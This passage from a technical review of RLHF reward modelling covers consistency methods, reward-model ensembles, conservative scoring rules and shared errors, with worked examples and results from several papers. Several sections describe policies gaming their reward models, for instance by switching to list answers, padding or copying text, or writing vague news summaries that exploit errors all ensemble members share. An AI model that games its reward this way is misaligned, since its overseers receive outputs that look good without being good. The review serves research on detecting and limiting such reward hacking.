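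Together, ConvexDA and RewardFusion closed less than a tenth of the gap between the reward model's score and the scores that people and GPT-4 reached on the same test. For the ICLR version, Shen and colleagues let people use search engines and translation tools, which raised their response consistency from 82.8% to 96.3%. GPT-4 reached 95.5% when asked which of two combinations of prompt and answer people would prefer. GPT-4 was a far more capable model, and its task was easier because it saw both combinations at once, while a reward model scores each text alone. But its result shows that most of the items have a right answer.

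The correlation between reward scores and human quality ratings is better evidence for the methods. With both methods, the rank correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.60 on the tweet data and from 0.36 to 0.42 on the summary data. This comparison uses real candidate answers to the same prompt, which is closer to what a reward model scores during RLHF.

### The trickle-down experiment

Shen and colleagues also tested whether a more consistent reward model trains a better policy, an influence they call a trickle-down effect. They trained two policies on questions from Stack Exchange, one with the standard reward model and the other with a more consistent one. Both policies started from the same SFT model, built on LLaMA-7B, and used PPO with an initial KL coefficient of 0.2.

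The preprint describes the second reward model as fine-tuned on contrast examples in its main text, but as trained with ConvexDA in its appendix. The ICLR version corrects the appendix to match the main text, so the experiment is evidence for fine-tuning on contrast examples. Shen and colleagues report no policy trained with ConvexDA or RewardFusion.

The difference matters because the contrast examples had a much larger effect. On the Stack Exchange data, they raised response consistency from 50.1% to 60.9%, while ConvexDA and RewardFusion together raised it to 53.6%. If consistency does improve the policy, ConvexDA and RewardFusion should improve it less than the contrast examples do.

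| Measure | Policy from standard reward model | Policy from contrast-tuned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, one turn | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 2.39 | 3.18 |
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Factuality | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| Acceptable answers | 44.0% | 52.0% |
| Rejected answers | 26.0% | 28.0% |

GPT-4 grades answers to MT-Bench's test questions from 1 to 10, so both policies did poorly. Human raters judged the other measures. For relevance, usefulness and factuality, a "yes" counted as 100%, a partial or uncertain verdict as 50%, and a "no" as zero. Of these three, only usefulness showed a statistically significant gain. Raters were less often unsure about the second policy's answers, so they accepted more of them but also rejected slightly more.

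The published samples are consistent with answers that are more useful but no more accurate. When asked how to put several lines of text on an iPhone button, the contrast-tuned policy gave a few lines of code that set the label's line-break mode. The other policy answered that there was no good way to do it in the design tool, then gave a long block of muddled code. Another question defined the function T(z) = (az + b)/(cz + d) with T(−d/c) as infinity, but the contrast-tuned policy answered that T(−d/c) was −b/c.

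In direct comparisons, raters preferred the contrast-tuned policy 42.2% of the time and the standard one 31.1% of the time, and were unsure about the remaining 26.7%. Three further raters gave similar results (43.2% and 31.8%). The reliability of these figures depends on the sample size, which is unclear. Shen and colleagues describe a sample of 500 questions, but 31.1% of 500 is 155.5, so the percentages cannot be simple shares of those questions. They may pool the verdicts of several raters. They would also fit 45 comparisons, with 19 wins, 14 losses and 12 undecided, in which case the difference could easily be due to chance.

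Shen and colleagues compared one finished policy from each reward model. They did not measure an over-optimisation curve, which would show how quality changed as each policy moved away from the SFT model. The better result could mean that quality peaked higher or later, or only that training happened to stop at a better point. We also can't be sure that consistency made the difference, because there were only two reward models and one had extra training data.

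### Accuracy and the quality of the policy

The two reward models in the trickle-down experiment were almost equally accurate on ordinary Stack Exchange pairs, at 67.3% and 67.9%. If the difference between their policies is real, accuracy on these pairs did not predict it. Later work has examined more directly whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how good the resulting policy will be.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that the most accurate reward models did not produce the best policies. They trained T5 language models with fewer than a billion parameters to write long answers to factual questions, and separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved each reward model at many stages of its training to get a range of accuracies (49% to 69% for relevance, for example), then trained policies against these versions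 with PPO. On all three measures, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy.

Chen and colleagues suggest that moderately accurate reward models give feedback better suited to the task and make training more stable, but their measurements don't show a single mechanism. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that produced the best policy gave higher and more variable scores for relevance, higher but steadier scores for factuality, and lower but more variable scores for completeness.

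The experiment is also a weak test of the claim. Three other reward models scored the policies, and they were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best of the models under test. Chen and colleagues also looked for the best result among many combinations of reward model and training time. A lucky result is more likely to come from one of the many intermediate reward models than from the single most accurate one.

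Theory gives better reasons to doubt that accuracy is enough. Accuracy measures how often a reward model puts two answers in the right order, but not how far apart it scores them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy learns slowly when the scores for its answers hardly vary. Reinforcement learning in effect compares each answer's score with the average, so small differences lead to small adjustments.

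Suppose one reward model scores three answers 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00, in the right order. Another scores them 3, −1 and 0, swapping the second and third. The second model is less accurate but scores the best answer much further above the others, so the policy can learn faster from it. The spread of scores also depends on which answers the policy tends to write, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another.

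When two answers to a prompt share many neighbours, RewardFusion's averaging brings their scores closer together. This removes some noise but may also slow learning.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, go further and show that some wrong scores speed up learning. In their simplest model, training changes the policy's internal score for an answer at the rate

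probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

A common, mediocre answer can therefore gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one. In one of their simulations, the excellent answer earns 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose the policy gives the excellent answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 20% and the others 79% (these percentages are invented for illustration). The average reward is then −0.62. The excellent answer's probability grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, and the mediocre answer's at 0.20 × 1.42, or about 0.284. The mediocre answer soon dominates, the average reward approaches 0.8, and progress nearly stops.

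Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, which makes the average reward −0.98. The excellent answer's rate is then about 0.020 and the mediocre answer's is slightly negative, so the error makes the policy move straight towards the excellent answer.

Other errors make little difference. If a bad answer already scores below the policy's average, it hardly matters how far below. According to one of the paper's theorems, a wrong score is also harmless if the initial policy almost never gives that answer, but only for a limited amount of training. The longer training lasts, the rarer the answer has to be, and this threshold shrinks exponentially. Heavy optimisation can therefore make these errors matter, so the theorem does not necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, who attributed over-optimisation to errors on unfamiliar answers.

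Shang and colleagues proved their results for a simplified policy with a single prompt, then used real language models to test whether more accurate reward models improve policies more. They trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, three times each, and used another reward model as the gold standard. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and how much it improved the policy stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

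They also tried a modified accuracy measure, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected answers all score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results better, but its correlations were also below 0.4. With only 13 reward models, a measured correlation of 0.4 could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. A useful relationship is therefore still possible, but the experiment gives little reason to choose a reward model by accuracy alone.

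Average accuracy also doesn't show where the errors are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons in its data while optimisation concentrates on answers the model greatly overrates.

A related problem arose in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training a language model. Its reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which did best in Zhou and Li's RMGAP test. The developers compared several sets of prompts for RLHF. When they trained on HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. Yet HelpSteer3 was the set on which the reward model put the widest average gap between preferred and rejected answers, a possible sign that it judged those prompts well. The developers concluded that it could not score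 answers to these more complex prompts reliably, and trained the final version on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF instead.

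## Ensembles of reward models (2023)

A reward model's score doesn't show how reliable that score is. A familiar answer and a bizarre one can both score 3.0, and training treats the two scores alike. In an ensemble, several reward models score the same answer, and disagreement between them can indicate that the scores are unreliable. In October 2023, Coste and colleagues published what they describe as the first study of using ensembles to counter over-optimisation in language models.

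### Why the models disagree about unfamiliar answers

The reward models in an ensemble can all train on the same preference pairs and differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the seed set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the layer that produces the score.

The ranking loss keeps the ensemble members in agreement on the labelled pairs but not elsewhere. In the earlier example of accuracy and length, suppose a reward model computes its score as a × accuracy + b × length, and the preferred answer in every training pair is one unit higher on both. The gap between the two scores is then a + b, so three models with (a, b) equal to (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) make identical predictions for all the training pairs. But if one answer is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter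 than the other, the gap is a − b, which is 1, 0 and −1 for the three models.

Heavy optimisation produces many such untested answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that, without a measure of uncertainty, the policy learns from their scores just as it does from more reliable ones.

Ensembles can help distinguish unfamiliar answers from controversial ones. If labellers split 60 to 40 over a common kind of pair, every member should learn the same small reward gap of about 0.4. Wide disagreement between members suggests that the data contain little information about the answer. In practice, label noise can blur this distinction. Coste and colleagues found much more disagreement from the start when they added such noise, probably because each member fitted the wrong labels in its own way.

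Disagreement among an ensemble's members is also only a partial warning of error. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that it can't reveal errors that all the members share. They also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who found that the uncertainty of a reward model ensemble was only weakly related to its error.

### Three ways to combine the scores

The simplest way to combine the scores r₁ to rₖ of k reward models is a convex combination, which is a weighted average:

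combined score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

As in RewardFusion, the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the result lies between the lowest and highest score. The plain mean gives every member the same weight, 1/k.

Averaging reduces errors that differ between members. If five members make independent errors of equal variance, the error of their mean has a fifth of that variance. This matters more under optimisation, because the answer with the highest score tends to be overrated. For normally distributed errors, Afrin and Shihab show that the average overrating of the best of n answers is at most √(2v log n), where v is the variance of the error in the combined score, leaving out any constant error shared by all answers to the prompt. With 12,500 answers, the limit is 4.3 standard deviations of a single model's error when one model is used, and 1.9 when the scores of five independent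 models are averaged.

However, a few very high scores can still raise the mean a long way. Coste and colleagues therefore compared it with two conservative rules. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the variance:

combined score = mean − λ × variance

Suppose five reward models score two answers as follows:

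| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 4.0, 3.5, 3.8, 0.5, 1.2 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Minimum | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 0.004 | 2.116 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2.00 | 1.54 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For B, the distances are 1.4, 0.9, 1.2, −2.1 and −1.4. Their squares add up to 10.58, so the variance is 10.58 / 5 = 2.116. B wins under the mean, but A wins under both conservative rules. B would still win under the variance rule if λ were below about 0.28.

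If at least one member does not overrate an answer, the minimum does not overrate it either, which the mean cannot guarantee. The minimum has no setting to tune, but it uses only the lowest score. The variance rule uses all the scores, and its result can be lower than all of them. With λ = 1, B would get 0.48, although its lowest score is 0.5.

Both conservative rules are also sensitive to the constant that training leaves free in each reward model. Suppose the fourth model scores all answers to this prompt 10 points lower. Its preferences and the order of the two means stay the same. But the minimum is now just the fourth model's score, and the variance for A rises from 0.004 to 16, as if the models disagreed strongly about it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward uncertainty, recommends the centring penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used, and notes that researchers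 often overlook it.

### Ensembles against a gold model

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in their simulation with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Ensembles usually had five proxies of the same size. They trained every proxy on the full set of 46,000 prompts, with two answers to each, because training on less data gives worse reward models. They ran the experiments with both the clean labels and the noisy labels (25% flipped). The proxies ranked between 60% and 75% of validation pairs correctly.

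It was hard to predict which individual proxies would lead to over-optimisation. The 44-million-parameter proxy with the highest validation loss did not under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. A developer who trained several reward models and kept the one with the lowest loss could therefore have chosen one that led to over-optimisation.

For best-of-n, the researchers sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt, or about 8.4 nats of KL. The abstract reports improvements of up to 70% over a single reward model. In the detailed results for the 44-million-parameter proxies, the final gold score improved by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

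Most of that gain came from using several models, and the conservative rules added little, since all three rules produced improvements of roughly this size. With noisy labels, however, the gold score eventually declined with the mean rule but not with the conservative rules.

Percentage gains in a reward score are also hard to interpret because they depend on where zero falls on the scale. Coste and colleagues also counted how often the ensemble's answer had a higher gold score than the one obtained with a single proxy. For the 44-million-parameter proxies with noisy labels, this win rate was 57.8% under the mean, 58.3% under the minimum and 58.2% under the variance rule. So the 75% gain corresponds to winning on about 58% of prompts, where 50% would mean no improvement.

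The conservative rules made more difference under PPO. These are the win rates for the smallest and largest proxies with noisy labels:

| Proxy size | Optimisation | Mean | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The PPO figures have a standard deviation of three to four points, depending on which single proxy is used for comparison. The mean of the smallest proxies was hardly better than one of them alone.

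Under PPO, both conservative rules reduced over-optimisation, but without a KL penalty the gold score still declined somewhat. A penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single proxy needed, stopped the decline with no notable loss of quality. With noisy labels, the mean worked best with a penalty of 0.1. Combining a conservative rule with a small penalty also worked when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000.

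The ensemble members disagreed more as the policy moved away from its starting point. When PPO maximised the mean on noisy labels, the variance between members rose to about 2.5 times its initial level. Under the variance rule with λ = 0.1, it rose by only about 20%. The larger rise supports treating disagreement as a warning, but the smaller one is weaker evidence, since a policy trained to keep the variance low will do so whether or not its answers are good.

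Ensembles of four reward models did better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member added little. Many values of λ worked about equally well. Ensembles still helped when the proxy reward models were nearly as large as the policy, so their benefit adds to that of a larger reward model. An ensemble also takes less compute to train than a larger model, because it only needs several rounds of fine-tuning on an existing model, while a larger one would need pretraining.

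When a prompt in the published samples asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single proxy wrote a long, looping answer that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. The ensemble policies were less repetitive but no more reliable on facts. The policy trained on the ensemble's minimum score put Seattle–Tacoma airport about 43 miles away, and the one trained with the variance rule put it about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 13 miles south of downtown.

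The simulation flips labels at random, so it leaves out the errors that human labellers share.

### Mixing ordinary and worst-case rewards

A policy trained only on the lowest score may become mediocre at everything. To avoid this, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, mixed the lowest score with an ordinary one:

reward = w × ordinary score + (1 − w) × lowest score

Setting w = 1 gives standard RLHF, and setting w = 0 gives the worst-case rule. If the ordinary score is the plain mean, answer B in the example beats A only when w is above 0.7.

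Yan and colleagues built one reward model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five output heads, each trained on a different random fifth of the data. Each head predicts a score and a standard deviation. The researchers take the ordinary score from the head with the smallest standard deviation, which they treat as the most confident, rather than averaging all five.

Their argument that the standard deviation measures confidence is not very strong. They show that training shrinks the standard deviation on average, but by their formula the average pressure to shrink is the same whether the head's score is right or wrong. A small standard deviation may therefore show only that the head was trained on many similar answers. The chosen head was slightly more accurate than an ordinary reward model trained on the same data (75.6% against 74.5%).

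The researchers trained policies with PPO for 800 steps, using six values of w, and tested them on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They report average improvements over standard RLHF of 2.42% for w = 0.4 and 2.03% for w = 0.6. These appear to be relative changes. Averaging the 15 accuracy scores in their results gives the following gains over standard RLHF, in percentage points:

| w | After 200 steps | After 800 steps |
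|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest score only) | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Mixing in the ordinary score helped early in training, but by 800 steps the lowest score alone did about as well as any mixture. The results support some caution in scoring, but they do not establish that a mixture is better than the lowest score alone. The differences are small, and the published figures have no error margins. Nearly a third of the gain for w = 0.4 comes from one test of school mathematics, GSM8K, where accuracy was 33.2% at the start, 31.5% after standard RLHF and 36.2% after training with the mixture.

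A separate comparison shows the same trade-off over time. Training on the lowest score gave better results than training on the highest on 12 of 16 measures. On some tests, the policy trained on the lowest score improved more slowly at first but kept improving, while the one trained on the highest score deteriorated. Training on the mean gave results between the two, and performance also tended to decline after about 800 steps.

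Yan and colleagues suggest that the minimum helps because it narrows the range of rewards, so that bad scores move the policy less. They tested the extreme case by replacing the scores with random numbers. After 200 steps, a policy trained on purely random rewards had deteriorated most, followed by one trained on the lowest of five random rewards, and then one trained on a constant reward. But by this reasoning the mean should help at least as much as the minimum. For five independent, normally distributed numbers, the standard deviation of the minimum is 0.67 times that of a single number, and that of the mean is only 0.45 times. The minimum's advantage over the mean must come from something else, such as its resistance to a single head that overrates an answer.

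### One formula for the three rules

The mean, the minimum and the variance rule began as practical methods, with little theory to guide the choice among them. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives all three from a single principle. It treats the reward for an answer as uncertain, and the ensemble members' scores as a sample from its range of possible values.

The derivation imagines an adversary who wants the answer to score badly. The adversary can shift weight from the high scores to the low ones, but pays a cost of κ times the KL divergence between the new weights and equal weights. The lowest total of weighted score and cost is

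combined score = −κ × log(average of e^(−r/κ))

For answer B with κ = 1, the adversary puts 62% of the weight on the score of 0.5, 31% on 1.2 and 7% on the three high scores together. The weighted average is 0.95, and adding the penalty of 0.68 gives B a combined score of 1.63.

When κ is very large, any shift is too expensive and the formula gives the mean. When κ is close to zero, shifting is free, all the weight goes to the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula simplifies exactly to the variance rule, with λ = 1/(2κ). These are the results for answer B:

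| κ | λ = 1/(2κ) | Exact formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.19 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.66 | −7.98 |

The variance rule approximates the exact formula well when caution is weak but poorly when it is strong. B's scores are far from normally distributed, with three clustered high and two clustered low. Unlike the variance rule, the exact formula never goes below the lowest score.

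*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* proposes using the same κ for the adversary's penalty and the policy's KL penalty by default, which would fix λ without tuning, though it allows the two to differ. This default looks doubtful at the settings that worked for Coste and colleagues. Their KL penalty of 0.01 would imply λ = 50, a hundred times the value of 0.5 that they found best for best-of-n. The paper suggests that a freely chosen λ may compensate for variances that don't match the real uncertainty. It reports no training experiments that could settle whether the default works.

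Disagreement is also hard to estimate accurately from a small ensemble. For normally distributed scores, the typical error in a variance estimated from k members is √(2/(k − 1)) of the true value. That is 71% with five members, and reducing it to 10% would take 201. An answer may therefore receive little or no penalty, or a heavy one, largely by chance.

Other ways of measuring uncertainty have not clearly replaced ensembles. *RewardUQ* compares two kinds of ensemble with two alternatives, on models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each method gives every answer a score with a margin around it, and counts as confident about a pair of answers if their ranges don't overlap. With a margin of one standard deviation, the range for answer A would be about 1.9 to 2.1 and for B about 1.0 to 4.2, so the ensemble would not be confident. The comparison favors methods that are confident when they are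 right and unsure when they are wrong.

A single linear output layer with a statistical uncertainty estimate did best in most settings, but an ensemble of small output networks beat it on one of the three training datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that leave the underlying language model unchanged did much better when that model had already been used as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They did not train any policies, so it is unclear how much over-optimisation would fall with better uncertainty estimates.

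### The cost of caution

Answer B may exploit flaws in three of the models that the other two don't have. Or it may be an excellent but unusual answer, such as a short proof by an unfamiliar method, which two models underrate because nothing like it was in their training data. The scores are the same in both cases, so a conservative rule applies the same penalty. It therefore marks down good answers along with bad ones whenever they are unlike the training data.

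The minimum is the harsher rule in this respect, because a low score from any one member is enough to give an answer a low score. The penalty also grows with the size of the ensemble. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true value, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. Unfamiliar answers lose the most, because the members' scores differ most on them. If the scores differed equally on every answer, they would all fall by the same amount and the penalty would not matter.

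Coste and colleagues warn that taking the minimum can lower performance for this reason, although it rarely did in their experiments. However, their gold scores are averages over many prompts, and an average can rise even if the policy loses some of its best and most original answers.

Uncertainty alone does not require caution. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* also derives an optimistic formula, κ × log(average of e^(r/κ)), by applying the ordinary rules of probability to the uncertain reward without assuming an adversary. For answer B with κ = 1, it gives 3.31, which is above the mean. The argument for the pessimistic formula is that over-optimisation favours overrated answers, so a high score on which the reward models disagree is more likely to be an error than the same score for an answer picked at random.

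A less wasteful response to disagreement would be to have people label the disputed answers and retrain the reward models on those labels. Good but unusual answers would then become familiar to the models. But according to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving found that choosing answers to label by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. Coste and colleagues collected all their labels before training the policy, and left open whether ensembles would help as much when the reward models keep learning from new labels.

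## Errors that every ensemble member shares

An ensemble can correct one reward model's error only if the other members don't make the same error. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., December 2023) tested how often this condition holds. Its ensembles usually beat single reward models, but the policies trained against them still learned to exploit errors that every member shared.

### The Google experiments

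The three tasks in the experiments were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without adding anything the article doesn't support. The first two had human preference labels. For the third, the reward model was a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another, so it needed no preference pairs.

They built the reward models on T5, a language model from Google, in sizes of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. For each size they pretrained T5 from scratch five times with different random seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the sample of text the model learned from. They fine-tuned each of the five models five times, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size, 225 in all.

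These models form two kinds of ensemble, each with five members. In a pretraining ensemble, every member comes from a different pretraining run. In a fine-tuning ensemble, all five start from the same pretrained model and differ only in the fine-tuning seed.

The policies were a 770-million-parameter T5 for the summaries and a small version of PaLM 2 for the conversations. The researchers optimised them with best-of-n (up to 64 summaries or 32 replies) and with 20,000 steps of PPO at several KL penalty strengths. In place of a gold model, they scored the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human labels. Because this model might share the smaller models' errors, they also prompted PaLM 2 Large, which had not seen those labels, to compare answers.

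### Similar accuracy, different choices

On ordinary test pairs, the 25 reward models for each task had nearly the same accuracy. At 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on conversations, with a standard deviation between models of less than one percentage point.

The differences appeared when each reward model picked the best of 64 summaries and the other models scored its choice:

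| Size of reward models | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

A randomly chosen summary scored 0.67 on average with the largest reward models. Choosing the best of 64 summaries with a 3-billion-parameter reward model raised the score by 2.21 points over that average when the same model did the scoring, but by only 1.68 points, about a quarter less, when reward models with different pretraining did.

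Two of these large models picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases when they had the same pretraining and 26% when they had different pretraining. Random choices would match less than 2% of the time.

PPO widened the disagreement between reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt at regular intervals during training and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the two models had different pretraining. They call this underspecification, because the preference data do not determine how to score the answers that an optimised policy produces.

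### Why the pretraining seed matters more

Reward models with the same pretraining agree more, but that doesn't make them more accurate. They also overrate the same answers. In the table, when a reward model's score is inflated compared with those of models from other pretraining runs, models from the same run reproduce more than half of the inflation.

Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model probably share errors because fine-tuning changes that model rather little. Pretraining determines which features of a text the model represents, and fine-tuning finds a combination of them that predicts the labels. Models that start with the same features tend to settle on similar combinations, including the same spurious features, whereas a new pretraining run changes the features.

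Pretraining ensembles did better in practice. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the larger T5 model was used to compare each chosen output with one from the SFT model. On Reddit summaries, with best-of-64, the chosen output won 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% for a pretraining ensemble, with both ensembles using the mean. On conversations, with best-of-32, the win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. Both kinds of ensemble also did significantly better than single models in PaLM 2's ratings, but the difference between the two kinds was significant only on Reddit summaries.

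The choice of ensemble members mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. Taking the mean usually worked best or nearly best, although more cautious rules did slightly better with the smallest reward models on summaries.

The next table shows the effect of weakening the KL penalty κ in PPO. The numbers are scores from the larger T5 model for the conversation task. The reward models have 220 million parameters each, and the ensemble averages their rewards.

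| κ | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Under a strong penalty, all three perform about equally because the policy can't move far enough to exploit anything. As the penalty weakens, the single model's policy gets worse first. The pretraining ensemble allows more optimisation and reaches a higher peak, but its policy also gets worse at κ = 0.025.

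Larger reward models delayed the decline. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, both kinds of ensemble were still improving at κ = 0.01, according to the T5 evaluator. In PaLM 2's comparisons, however, the policies' win rate fell at high KL even with these reward models. An evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models can evidently miss some of the decline.

The advantage of pretraining ensembles may also shrink as models grow. On Reddit summaries with κ = 0.01, the pretraining ensemble scored 2.04 and the fine-tuning ensemble 1.56 at 770 million parameters, but at 3 billion they scored 2.37 and 2.36. The evidence is mixed, because the best-of-64 results still showed a gap at 3 billion.

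### The hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways the trained policies' answers differed sharply from both the SFT model's answers and the preference data. They found five such differences with 770-million-parameter reward models. Averaging the scores of a pretraining ensemble prevented none of them.

In conversations, the policy began to answer with lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but after PPO roughly 50% of the answers were, both for the ensemble's policy and for those trained on three of its members. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a developer who checked the data for a link between lists and preference would have found none. The reward models seem to have extrapolated from other features that lists also have.

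PPO roughly doubled the length of Reddit summaries and the length of the longest passage copied word for word from the post. In the data, labellers slightly favoured longer summaries and summaries that copied more, and PPO turned these preferences into a dominant style.

News summaries instead quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers, under every member of the ensemble. A vague summary is less likely to contradict the article. If it mentions "several people" in court, for example, it can't get their number wrong. This shared tendency may explain why ensembles brought little improvement on this task and why the two kinds of ensemble performed about equally. This failure also differs in kind from the other two. Short, vague summaries may be consistent with the article, so the reward models could be judging consistency correctly while the reward leaves out informativeness. Adding more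 reward models trained to measure consistency would not fix that.

Eisenstein and colleagues offer an explanation for the ensembles' failure to detect these changes. Ensemble members tend to disagree about cases close to the boundary between good and bad answers. They disagree much less about cases far from the training data, where they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Heavy optimisation moves the policy towards these distant cases.

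### How correlation limits averaging

The benefit of averaging depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated. Let each member's error have variance s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two members. The variance of the mean of k errors is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

[k·s² + k(k − 1)·r·s²] / k² = s²(r + (1 − r)/k)

If k reward models each have error variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r, the error of their average has variance s²(r + (1 − r)/k). When r is zero, averaging five models cuts the variance to a fifth of s². When r is 0.6, five models cut it only to 0.68 s². Fifty models cut it to 0.608 s², about a tenth less than five do, and no number of models can bring it below 0.6 s².

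The same result can be stated as an effective number of independent members, k / (1 + (k − 1)r). Five members with r = 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and fifty are equivalent to about 1.6.

Correlation between the members' errors also lowers their disagreement. The expected variance between their scores for one answer is s²(1 − r)(k − 1)/k, assuming that they share the same scale and the same constant for each prompt. For five members with r = 0.6, this variance is 0.32 s² and the error variance of the mean is 0.68 s². With r = 0.9, they are 0.08 s² and 0.92 s². The two variances always add up to s², so for a given s² an ensemble looks more certain as its average becomes less reliable.

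### A bias that causes no disagreement

Suppose all five members overrate long answers. The following scores are for a short answer and a padded version of it that is no better, where padding adds 1.5 to every score:

| | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 3.5, 3.6, 3.4, 3.5, 3.5 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Minimum | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Variance | 0.004 | 0.004 |
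| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2.00 | 3.50 |

The padded answer wins by 1.5 under all three rules. If each member's score is q + b + uⱼ, where q is the true quality, b the shared bias and uⱼ the member's own error, then the mean is q + b plus the average of the uⱼ, and the minimum is q + b plus the lowest uⱼ. The variance doesn't contain b, because b cancels when the mean is subtracted from each score. Any other convex combination of the scores also keeps all of b, because its weights sum to one.

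Unlike the constant that training leaves free for each prompt, this bias differs between answers, so it changes their ranking.

Afrin and Shihab's proof that disagreement can't reveal shared errors also applies to any other calculation on the scores, because adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves the scores unchanged. Five scores of about 3.5 could come from an excellent answer that the models judge correctly or a mediocre one that they all overrate by 1.5. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the ensemble, such as a human label or a program that checks the answer, or an extra assumption about how the errors arise.

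They also tested on a small scale whether disagreement helps to choose training data. They used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model either on the prompts where the reward models disagreed most or on random prompts. Choosing by disagreement raised the score from a separate reward model by 0.023, but with only three training runs per method, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, so the effect could be zero or negative.

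### A guarantee for a finite search

Shared errors do not make averaging useless. Afrin and Shihab work out how much damage correlated errors can do when an ensemble picks the best of n answers. They divide each score into the answer's true quality, a constant for the prompt, and an error that varies between answers, and they assume that:

- all members' scores are on a common scale;
- the candidate answers come from a fixed distribution, over which each member's errors average zero;
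- extreme errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution of known variance, for every weighted sum of the members' errors (the technical term is sub-Gaussian).

The errors of different candidates need not be independent. Under these assumptions, the limit of √(2v log n) on average overrating still holds when members' errors are correlated, with v as the variance in the last assumption for the ensemble's mean error. A second limit concerns the quality lost by choosing the wrong answer. The chosen answer has the highest combined score, so

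quality of best answer − quality of chosen answer ≤ error on chosen answer − error on best answer

The right-hand side is at most the distance between the largest and smallest errors among the n candidates, and its expected value is at most 2√(2v log n). For n = 64 and normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the limits are:

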